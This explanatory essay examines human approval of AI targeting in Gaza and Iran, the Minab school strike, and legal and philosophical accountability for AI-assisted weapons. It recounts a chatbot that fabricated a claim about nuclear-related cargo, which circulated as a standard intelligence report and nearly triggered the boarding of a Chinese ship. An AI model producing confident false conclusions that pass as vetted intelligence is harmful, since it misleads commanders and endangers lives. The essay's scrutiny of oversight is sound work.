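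The Air Force also plans to teach everyone basic AI literacy, though it had announced no start date when Aviation A2Z's *US Air Force launches AI training program for all airmen* (2026) described the programme. A short course that moves airmen from little knowledge of AI to a moderate amount may make them rely on it more before they know when to doubt it. In the nine-country study, people with a moderate background in AI changed their answers after its advice more often than those with very little. However, that study compared different people at one time, so it does not show how a course would affect any one person.

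Deeper training may work better. Among people in that study who had done poorly in practice, those with more background in AI made better use of its advice. About 50% of the changes they made to their answers were improvements at the lowest levels of AI knowledge, compared with nearly 70% at the highest. Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* that the think tank RAND has proposed certificates that airmen could accumulate to build AI skills over time.

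Kahn argues that armed forces are well placed to reduce overreliance because they control training, procedures and equipment testing. For a target-recognition system, instructors could have operators practise with advice that is right in some conditions and wrong in others, then show them their errors. Ellis would learn to start by checking the labels the system gives in dust. A Patriot crew would practise on false alarms as well as missiles.

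The Air Force could test such a course by randomly choosing which airmen take it first, then giving everyone the same identification task. It should include only cases in which the AI contradicts the airman's first answer, and count separately how often airmen accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. A good course would reduce both errors, while one that merely made airmen suspicious would reduce the first and increase the second.

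Even a good course would not give Ellis time to check 60 labels in an hour. Her commander would have to give her help, slow the system down or change what it does with labels that nobody has checked.

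## How did human approval work in recent wars that used AI for targeting?

In the wars in Gaza and Iran, people approved AI recommendations, often without the time or information to check them. Israeli personnel reportedly spent seconds on each person that a system called Lavender marked as a militant. US commanders approved strikes in Iran despite warnings that their target data was out of date, and one strike hit a school. During the same war, a chatbot's error nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. The reporting on these cases does not document any approver who distrusted the AI and approved its output anyway.

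### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli decision-support system that helped to identify suspected militants in the war that began in October 2023. The main allegation, which the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published in April 2024, is that military personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender early in the war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*).

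Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told +972 that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and, at its peak, had marked as many as 37,000. If a tenth of those were mistakes, about 3,700 people were wrongly on the list. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. That check would reveal a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian marked because he shared a fighter's name or used his old phone.

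The Israeli army rejected this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues also doubt early reports that operators had only seconds to decide, calling them "likely incorrect" in a footnote to their West Point study. They cite later reporting by The Washington Post and conclude that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. They do not say how long reviews took. Records of how long each file stayed open before approval would help settle this, but the army has not published any.

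If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important decision was how confident the software had to be before a person became a target. Suppose that with a strict threshold it marks 1,000 people and is wrong about 5% of them, or 50. With a looser threshold it marks 5,000 and is wrong about 10%, or 500. Even if careful reviewers caught half the errors on the longer list, 250 would remain, five times as many as on the shorter list with no review.

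A commander who chose the looser threshold would have accepted most of those errors before any reviewer saw a name. The review may also have been hasty. If both happened, reviewers had little time to find a larger number of errors.

### Maven and 1,000 targets in a day

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that the US military's Maven Smart System enabled strikes on 1,000 targets that day. Maven, which Palantir built, combines intelligence from many sources and uses machine learning to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, it gave senior commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days.

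If reviewers had checked all 1,000 targets within those 24 hours, the average time for each would have been:

time per target = number of reviewers × 86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000

No published source says how many people reviewed the targets, so the staffing in this table is assumed.

| Assumed reviewers, each target checked once | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| 1, working without a break | 86 seconds |
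| 20, all working without a break | 29 minutes |
| 20, each working a 12-hour shift | 14 minutes |
| 2,000, all working without a break | 48 hours |

Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people. The older cell had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Not everyone in either group would have reviewed targets, but matching the old cell's output with so few people still leaves far less human attention for each target.

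Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which relays reporting by The Washington Post, describes a large amount of intelligence on each target, some of it several years old. Half an hour may be too short to read all of it, though it is enough to look up a building on an online map.

The table probably understates the time available, because officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for years. If 20 reviewers had spent 12 hours a day on the list for the two weeks before the war, they would have had nearly three and a half hours for each target. But officials reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, which left less time for each. The 24-hour limit matters more for targets that appear after the fighting starts, such as a missile launcher that has just moved.

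Witnesses raised a similar concern about speed in Congress on 16 September 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports they said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The time available for each review supports their concern if reviewers have to keep pace with the strikes. When planners choose targets months ahead, reviewers may have enough time but still work from bad information.

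### The strike on the school in Minab

One of the strikes on 28 February hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. US outlets reported at least 165 deaths, while Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The US target data did not reflect the change. According to Ynet's *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike*, a person familiar with the preliminary US findings said US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had used coordinates based on old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

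An analyst flagged the change in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst used a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

A simple check could have revealed the mistake. The school had its own website, was labelled on online maps, and had murals visible from space. One source told The Washington Post (2026) that the target list described the building as a factory. If so, a reviewer who compared the entry with a current map would have seen that the map showed a school.

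Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that cuts had removed 90% of the military's civilian-harm teams, which help to vet targets. Those teams might have checked the target, but even a larger team might have missed the error, as earlier reviewers had.

The Pentagon had not released its findings on the school strike by mid-July, when lawmakers demanded them, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The public account of the cause therefore depends mostly on unnamed officials. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had struck the school and that the strike was a war crime, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Geo News, 2026). Legal responsibility is a separate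 question from what the approvers knew.

### What the commanders knew

CNN reported in July that senior US commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, and had gone ahead with strikes, including one that hit a school. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites two sources who attributed the decision to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and who said it contributed directly to the strike on the school.

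The warnings were about target data in general, while the analyst's note was about one building. Commanders could have known that many entries were old without knowing that this one was a school, so the warnings don't contradict the report that the note never reached them.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that analysts could not update everything before the strikes began. As an example with invented staffing figures, if re-checking a target takes an analyst two hours, 20 analysts working 12 hours a day would need more than eight days to re-check 1,000 targets. They could check the 100 entries closest to schools, homes and hospitals on an ordinary map in ten hours. The building in Minab would have been among those 100, because online maps showed the school. Commanders may therefore have had choices besides checking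 everything and checking nothing.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) calls the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Both can be true, since commanders inherited a bad database but still decided to use it.

The military may also have been slow to learn from the strike. Investigators interviewed service members who had taken part, but CNN's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see the details. Commanders still launching strikes could have used that information to avoid similar mistakes.

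CNN's sources also complained that leaders had not ordered the third stage of the standard damage assessment, a full review of satellite images and other intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. The officer in charge of the investigation reportedly submitted a first version of the report in April, and Central Command kept it. President Trump said in July that he did not think there could be a conclusive report, though he accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have been the cause.

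### Was the software to blame?

Outdated data is the best-supported cause of the strike, and the role of AI is much less certain. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were at fault, and thought human error more likely. It also said that Claude, Anthropic's language model, does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that, contrary to early reports, a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing the target.

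It remains unclear whether the US used AI to identify the school in Minab, Iran, as a target. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether it had used AI, including Maven, to do so. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* also treats the question as unresolved.

Maven could have contributed without misidentifying anything. If the target database listed the school as a military site, Maven would have passed on the mistake by reading the entry correctly. It could also have increased the number of old entries that people needed to check, because it made it practical to prepare far more strikes at once. A commander might have correctly trusted Maven to process its data accurately and still received the wrong output.

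Keating cites Bloomberg's September report that Palantir responded with upgrades meant to make Maven re-review the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. This could help if the software searches for recent images or rejects entries past a certain age, but it would help less if the software only re-read the same old file. The analyst's 2019 note would still be missing unless engineers linked the tool that held it to the target database. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases had never had such a link.

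A software update also cannot make commanders act on a warning. They reportedly had warnings before the strike and bypassed them. A rule blocking any strike based on old data until a named officer gave a written reason would be harder to ignore, but it would slow the campaign, which the commanders reportedly wanted to avoid.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN revealed that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran. The fullest summary is by Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. CNN's four sources described these steps:

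1. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave an AI chatbot intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of what it was carrying.
2. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo included components connected to a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
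4. US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were getting ready to board.
5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and called off the operation.

One source called the report "entirely false" and said the episode "almost started a war". China's likely response is unknown, but boarding a ship from a nuclear-armed country on false evidence would have been dangerous.

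The chatbot's output reached military operations through an ordinary document. The chatbot did not control a weapon or belong to a system like Maven that prepares targets. The officers planning the interception may not have known that AI had produced the central claim, because the familiar format made it look like conventional intelligence. If so, even an officer who distrusted every chatbot might still have approved the boarding, because the report appeared to be a colleague's work.

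Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who co-wrote the 2018 survey of ground troops' views on drones, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She said AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source. Labelling every AI-assisted claim and linking it to the original documents would address part of that problem. CNN found that US military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

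Human review worked in this case, though very late. The officials who stopped the operation went back to the original intelligence instead of rereading the finished report. CNN does not explain what made them look again, so it is unclear whether they followed a routine procedure or one person happened to be suspicious.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say where the ship was going. The accounts also do not identify the chatbot or the person who approved the preparations. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, so the story relies on four anonymous sources.

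### Can AI make targeting more precise?

Three failures do not show that AI makes targeting worse overall. Human analysts also choose wrong targets, and journalists are more likely to hear about a disaster than about a strike that AI helped prevent. Even *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* (Getto, 2026), which calls for strict legal limits, accepts that military AI has proved effective in Ukraine, particularly along its more defined front lines.

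Minab can be used to argue for more automation. Human reviewers missed the school several times, so a reliable automated check might have saved the people in it. Software could compare every target with current maps, websites and satellite images, and flag any that look like schools. Fatigue would not affect it, even after hundreds of entries.

But greater precision may not reduce deaths if it also leads commanders to order more strikes. Suppose that without AI a force makes 100 strikes and hits the wrong target four times, an error rate of 4%. With AI, its error rate falls to 2%, but it makes 1,000 strikes and hits the wrong target 20 times. The additional strikes might still be justified if they shortened the war, but the lower error rate alone would not justify them.

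An accurate system can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better version of Maven could therefore make fewer mistakes, while approvers became less likely to notice each one. No published figures appear to compare the error rates of AI-assisted and other strikes in Gaza or Iran, so the claim that AI has improved precision there remains untested.

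### Did anyone approve a system they distrusted?

In most of the cases, people seem to have relied too much on the AI or had too little time to review its recommendations. Getto argues that a person who must approve a thousand recommendations in a day is rubber-stamping them rather than deliberating. The approvals would look the same whether that person trusted the system, distrusted it or had no opinion.

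In Gaza, the officers reportedly knew that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time, but this does not mean they distrusted it. One officer told +972 that they had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a grieving soldier.

The commanders who approved the strikes in Iran are the closest example of officers approving strikes despite doubt. The warnings they bypassed were about the data, not the AI, but anyone who doubts a database should also doubt recommendations based on it. CNN's sources did not say what the commanders believed. The commanders may have thought the warnings were serious and accepted the risk, or they may have dismissed them as routine because old data was not unusual. The Decoder reports that some US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

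The analyst in the Chinese ship case apparently relied on the chatbot's answer enough to turn it into a formal report. Nothing in CNN's account suggests that the analyst doubted it.

Stanislav Petrov is the best-known officer who distrusted a warning system and withheld his approval. In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system he was monitoring indicated a US missile launch. He judged the alarm false and did not report it to his superiors. Getto attributes this to Petrov's knowledge that the system was new and untested, and adds that he had only one alarm to weigh and time to doubt it. A reviewer with 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets would have much less chance to act on the same doubt.

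Approvers who doubted the AI in Gaza or Iran might have had good reason not to tell a journalist, so there may have been some even though no case is documented. The interviews from the Minab investigation might contain one, if investigators asked the service members what they thought of Maven as well as how they used it.

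## Who is accountable when the person who approved a weapon had doubts?

Doubting a weapon does not by itself make the approver legally responsible for the deaths it later causes. It matters more whether they acted on the doubt by testing further, limiting the weapon's use or warning its operators. Even so, a weapon can kill civilians without any individual having committed a crime, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone is then to blame.

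### The colonel, the lieutenant and the minibus

In an invented case, Colonel Hale evaluates a classifier that labels vehicles in drone video as military or civilian. In tests near towns, it labelled 6 of 50 civilian vehicles (12%) as military. Soldiers watching the video without it make the same mistake 15% of the time. Hale writes in a memo that he does not trust the classifier near towns. He recommends fielding it anyway, on condition that units there confirm each label with a second sensor. A senior official approves it, but nobody copies the condition into the operators' manual.

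Eight months later, Lieutenant Novak's platoon comes under fire outside a town. The classifier labels a minibus as military. Novak has 40 seconds to decide and no second sensor, and she has never heard of the memo. She orders a strike, which kills nine civilians.

| Who | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant Novak | The label and what the video showed | Whether to strike |
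| Her battalion commander | Two earlier reports of mislabelled cars | How the battalion used the classifier |
| Colonel Hale | The error rate near towns | His recommendation, and whether he followed up on the condition |
| Senior approver | Hale's memo | Whether to field the classifier, and with what limits |
| Supplier | How it had trained the classifier | The design, and what it disclosed |

### Did the lieutenant break the law?

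Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time. Novak might have asked the drone to circle once more, unless her soldiers would have died because of the delay.

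A court would judge the officer on what she knew or could reasonably have found out, not on what investigators learned later. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after a German general whom a US tribunal acquitted in 1948 of needlessly destroying property in Norway. He had misjudged the military need, but the tribunal accepted that he honestly believed in it.

Even if Novak took too few precautions, she may not have committed a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers intentional attacks on civilians, and an officer who honestly believes that a minibus carries fighters does not intend to attack civilians. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a lower standard and accepted recklessness. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (Devitt, 2022) defines a reckless person as one who can foresee harm but does nothing to prevent it, and a negligent person as one who does not consider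 the probable harm. Given what she knew, Novak was at most negligent.

In US practice, accountability depends heavily on intent. In 2015 a US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Military investigators found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but concluded that this was not a war crime because their errors were unintentional. The military disciplined service members but prosecuted none. Talbert and Wolfendale, in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, object that calling such killings "honest errors" wrongly excuses the people involved from moral blame. An error that is honest at the moment of the strike can still result from earlier carelessness.

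### When a commander "should have known"

Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) explains that under command responsibility, military commanders answer for war crimes by their subordinates if they failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent them. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, it is enough that the commander "should have known" about the crimes, so commanders cannot avoid responsibility by ignoring the reports they receive.

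This doctrine does not fit the minibus strike well. Hale never commanded Novak, so he had no power to control what she did. Her battalion commander had that power, but if Novak made an honest mistake, there was no crime for him to prevent. The classifier cannot commit a crime either, however often it is wrong. The two earlier reports of mislabelled cars matter more to the commander's own duty to take precautions, since he could have ordered a second check near towns.

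The United States has not joined the court. Congress wrote a "should have known" test into the law on military commissions, which try foreign detainees. The code that governs US troops contains no equivalent general offence. An American officer in the battalion commander's position would more likely face a charge such as dereliction of duty, or a career-ending reprimand.

### How the memo could hurt or help the colonel

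A prosecutor could use Hale's memo to show that he foresaw the danger and signed anyway, a first step toward proving recklessness. Hale's lawyer could respond that the memo shows diligence, because he tested the classifier, compared it with the existing method, told the approver what he had found and proposed a safeguard. Under Devitt's definition, the lawyer has the better argument, because a reckless person does nothing to prevent the harm.

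Hale's defence has two weak points. If his job included checking afterwards that the condition reached the manual, he failed to do it. He also tested the classifier on only 50 vehicles. It got six wrong, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 24%, and the classifier might have been worse than the soldiers it was helping. His defence would be stronger if he had recorded this uncertainty and asked for more trials.

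He would have been no less responsible if he had said nothing, because he would have known the same facts. His knowledge would only have been harder to prove. Avoiding the test results would not have protected him morally either. Devitt argues that ignorance does not excuse people who kept themselves uninformed.

An officer who thinks mainly about punishment may still prefer silence. Suppose 100 colonels each approve a weapon they doubt. If they all keep quiet, ten weapons kill civilians, and investigators can prove enough to punish one colonel. If they all record their doubts in memos and the warnings reach the users, only five weapons kill civilians. But the memos make good evidence, so investigators punish half of the five colonels who approved those weapons, or 2.5 on average. Recording doubts would be riskier for the colonels than silence unless investigators punished at most one in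 five.

These figures are invented, but the worry behind them has some support. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, a 2026 survey of fire service personnel, cites research in which people held the occupants of fully automated cars responsible for crashes. They did so partly because they expected the occupants to foresee harm, and a memo like Hale's is written proof that its writer did foresee it.

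### What the state and the supplier owe

Under the Hague Convention of 1907, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do in war and may owe compensation if they break the rules, even if nobody has identified a guilty individual. With Hale's memo as their best evidence, the victims' families could argue that the military as a whole failed to take a feasible precaution, because people in one part of it knew about the errors near towns and never told those who ordered the strike.

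US law generally bars victims from suing the government for compensation over its forces' combat activities. Another state can bring a claim, as Iran did after the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting legal liability.

The supplier has a separate defence, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter co-pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer over an escape hatch that opened outwards. The court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect under state law if:

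- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Hale's memo would help the supplier meet the third condition because it shows that the government already knew the classifier made errors near towns, so the supplier had no duty to warn it about them. The first condition is harder to apply to learned software. If the contract specified only an overall accuracy of 90%, a court might doubt that anyone in government had approved the design feature that caused the errors.

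Courts have also protected suppliers when the harm occurred in combat. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed claims by families of the airliner's victims against companies that had built the *Vincennes*'s Aegis combat system, reasoning that Congress did not want combat to lead to such lawsuits. Courts have since disagreed about whether this protection covers contractors that depart from the military's instructions.

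The supplier is also harder to hold accountable because its errors may occur years before a strike. Responsible Statecraft reports that people make classification errors while training a model, and by the time someone dies, the link to those errors is obscure. The law professor Laurie Blank calls this "temporal accountability collapse". If the supplier's staff had labelled many rural minibuses as troop carriers, an investigator would need the training data to find out.

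### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think learning machines create a deeper problem than missing evidence. The argument dates from 2004, when Matthias wrote in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires them to know the relevant facts, decide freely and have alternatives.

An ordinary machine's manual passes control from the maker to the user by describing what the machine will do. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns the house down is responsible, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. A machine that learns in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. Neither the maker nor the operator could have predicted this, so neither can fairly be blamed. He thought society could not realistically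 give up such machines and would have to address the gap in its morals and laws. Two decades later he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling powerful technology companies.

By Matthias's standard, Novak did not control the classifier, because her manual did not mention its errors near towns, but a person left that warning out. Hale could predict that the classifier would mislabel roughly one civilian vehicle in eight, though not which ones. Matthias replies that a statistic cannot rule out error and so does not settle who is responsible. That seems too strict, since commanders who fire artillery also know only roughly how many shells will miss. His argument would be stronger if the classifier kept learning in the field, because Hale's tests would then describe a version that no longer existed.

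Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft directed by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and considers whom to try for the crime:

- **The programmers** are not to blame if they disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong target, or if it learned to make choices they could not predict.
- **The commander** who sent it accepted a risk, but the more the machine really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choices.
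- **The machine** cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but cannot be fully responsible for them. He holds that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He accepts that some accidents will be nobody's fault, but argues that an army should not use a kind of weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

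Sparrow writes that once the makers of a weapon have made its limits clear, responsibility passes to those who send it into battle anyway. On that view, the senior approver and Hale carry more of the blame than the supplier, and Novak, who never saw the disclosure, carries less. Sparrow also accepts that the autonomous weapons of his time resembled other long-range weapons that can go astray. A classifier with a known error rate is much closer to those than to his bomber. However, he adds that a version of the problem arises when a pilot makes the final decision but depends on an AI to tell friend from foe, which is Novak's situation.

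Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command already settles who is accountable, because a military hierarchy distributes responsibility among its members. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025), a paper on human will and control, argues that a weapon can extend its user's will even when nobody supervises it, so the user remains responsible. Among lawyers, Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes that targeting mistakes must always leave an accountability gap.

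The two sides disagree mainly about whether people can be responsible for deaths they risked but did not choose. If they can, Hale, the approver and whoever left out the warning share responsibility for the minibus deaths. Schulzke's answer then works, but it can still feel inadequate, because five people who were each slightly careless may deserve only slight blame for nine deaths. Someone who had agreed in advance to take the blame could resign or apologise for all nine, but that agreement would not make them guilty.

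### The moral crumple zone

In practice, the wrong person may get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people hold a human operator responsible for the failure of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged filter accidentally cut off the flow of water, and a relief valve then stuck open and drained cooling water from the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and the operators, who thought there was too much water, shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks but kept the reactor running. Within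 two weeks of the accident, a newspaper headline blamed "human error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse but objects to treating their actions as the whole explanation.

The operator of an automated system can face criminal charges when the system fails. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona failed to recognise a woman crossing the road with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, as *Unsafe at any AUC*, a 2026 paper on lessons from past disasters, recounts. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while Uber faced no criminal charges. The paper warns that a "human in the loop" can shift liability to users while the system's providers disclaim responsibility for harm. One practical reason, according to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), is that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue.

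Novak is the obvious crumple zone in the minibus case, because she gave the order and every screen she looked at was recorded. Devitt calls soldiers in her position "cooked apples", good people whom the military has put in a situation where they cannot decide well. Devitt also cites the political scientist Neta Crawford, who distinguishes genuine accidents from civilian deaths caused by an organisation's own rules and procedures. The strike looks like an accident from Novak's position, but anyone who has read Hale's file would see it as the result of a procedure that lost a warning.

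### Whom the public blames

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of the US public. The experiments varied how work was divided between human and machine, and measured how much people blamed the drone operator when a mistake killed civilians. People blamed the operator less as the machine became more autonomous. They also had less interpersonal trust in more autonomous systems, but their trust in the systems' reliability hardly changed.

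This suggests that the public makes some allowance for an operator's lack of control, which is better for Novak than Elish's cases imply. However, *Public Perception, Approval of and Blame Attribution in Using Military Drones*, a University of Houston thesis, found that people tended to blame the human whatever the level of automation. Both findings could be true if greater autonomy reduces the blame placed on humans but they still receive most of it.

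People may also be judging conduct more than autonomy. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies in which participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, whether human or machine. In the third study, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. If that holds for people in an organisation, publishing Hale's memo could reduce the blame on Novak by giving the public someone else to blame.

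Overseers can feel less responsible without holding anyone else more responsible. In *Don't blame me*, a 2026 experiment on human oversight, an AI limited participants to six, four, two or one possible actions. Those left with a single action felt less responsible if a crash followed, but participants did not hold the AI or its developer any more responsible. An interface that offered Novak only "strike" or "abort" might have a similar effect.

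### Judgment at the moment of force, or in the design?

Two essays published in 2026 by the Modern War Institute at West Point place the decisive human judgment at opposite ends of the process. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that it belongs at the moment force is used. In August 2009 he led a US Army Ranger platoon through a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

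Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in what he was hearing. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean. But he argues that in close ground combat, a machine compares patterns and cannot judge what a child crouching by a road is doing.

In the other Modern War Institute essay, Michael Santoro, a management professor, argues that last-minute human control is least reliable where the stakes are highest. He imagines soldiers looking for a white van that intelligence has linked to a threat. Any rule for attacking vans will miss some real threats and hit some innocent drivers, and reducing one kind of error increases the other. Santoro wants senior people to set that balance in advance, and operators to watch for signs that the whole system is failing.

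The military already treats an honest mistake differently from negligence or intentional wrongdoing. Santoro would extend those distinctions to engineers who ignored known failures and procurement officers who failed to check what they were buying. Under this scheme, Hale would probably be judged favorably, but whoever dropped his condition would not.

Ramos's story is better evidence for clear responsibility than for human accuracy, since he had elite soldiers and several sources and still got it wrong. Santoro's argument holds only if the operator has no more information than the system. If Novak could see children boarding the minibus on another camera, she should overrule the label. With only the label and 40 seconds, she could add little, and the important decision was Hale's. Santoro also assumes that the people who made the earlier decisions will take responsibility for them, which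 they did not do in this case.

### Recording doubts, protecting objectors and naming an owner

Recorded dissent would have helped only if it had reached Novak. The military could require approvers to answer each written doubt, and could refuse to release a weapon until its conditions appear in the manual. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives" to keep commanders responsible for autonomous weapons. A written instruction from the battalion commander not to rely on the classifier near towns would have done that here.

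Officers also need a reason to record their doubts honestly. After aircraft accidents, US military safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a separate legal investigation collects its own evidence. A similar rule could stop prosecutors from using a doubt recorded in good faith as proof of guilt. It should not protect an officer who hid test results. One drawback is that families of the dead might never see the document that explained the deaths.

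US law forbids reprisals against service members who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial danger to public safety to an inspector general or to Congress. A technical disagreement about a 12% error rate may not qualify. Even if it did, Hale would struggle to prove that he missed a promotion because of the memo. An operator who objects has fewer options, since soldiers must obey lawful orders and an order to use an imperfect classifier is usually lawful. The military could let platoon leaders suspend a system for 48 hours while someone reviews it.

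Naming one accountable owner addresses the failure that contributed most to the deaths of the nine civilians. Hale was what *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) calls an "integrator", someone responsible for linking developers with users. But nobody had told him that the job continued after he signed. An owner would keep a list of open conditions, have the power to withdraw the classifier, and remain answerable after moving to another post.

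An owner without that power would just be a higher-ranking person to blame for failures they could not prevent. The owner's responsibility should also add to everyone else's instead of replacing it, so that the others keep checking. If there had been an owner in this case, that person would have had the unmet second-sensor condition on their list for eight months before the strike.
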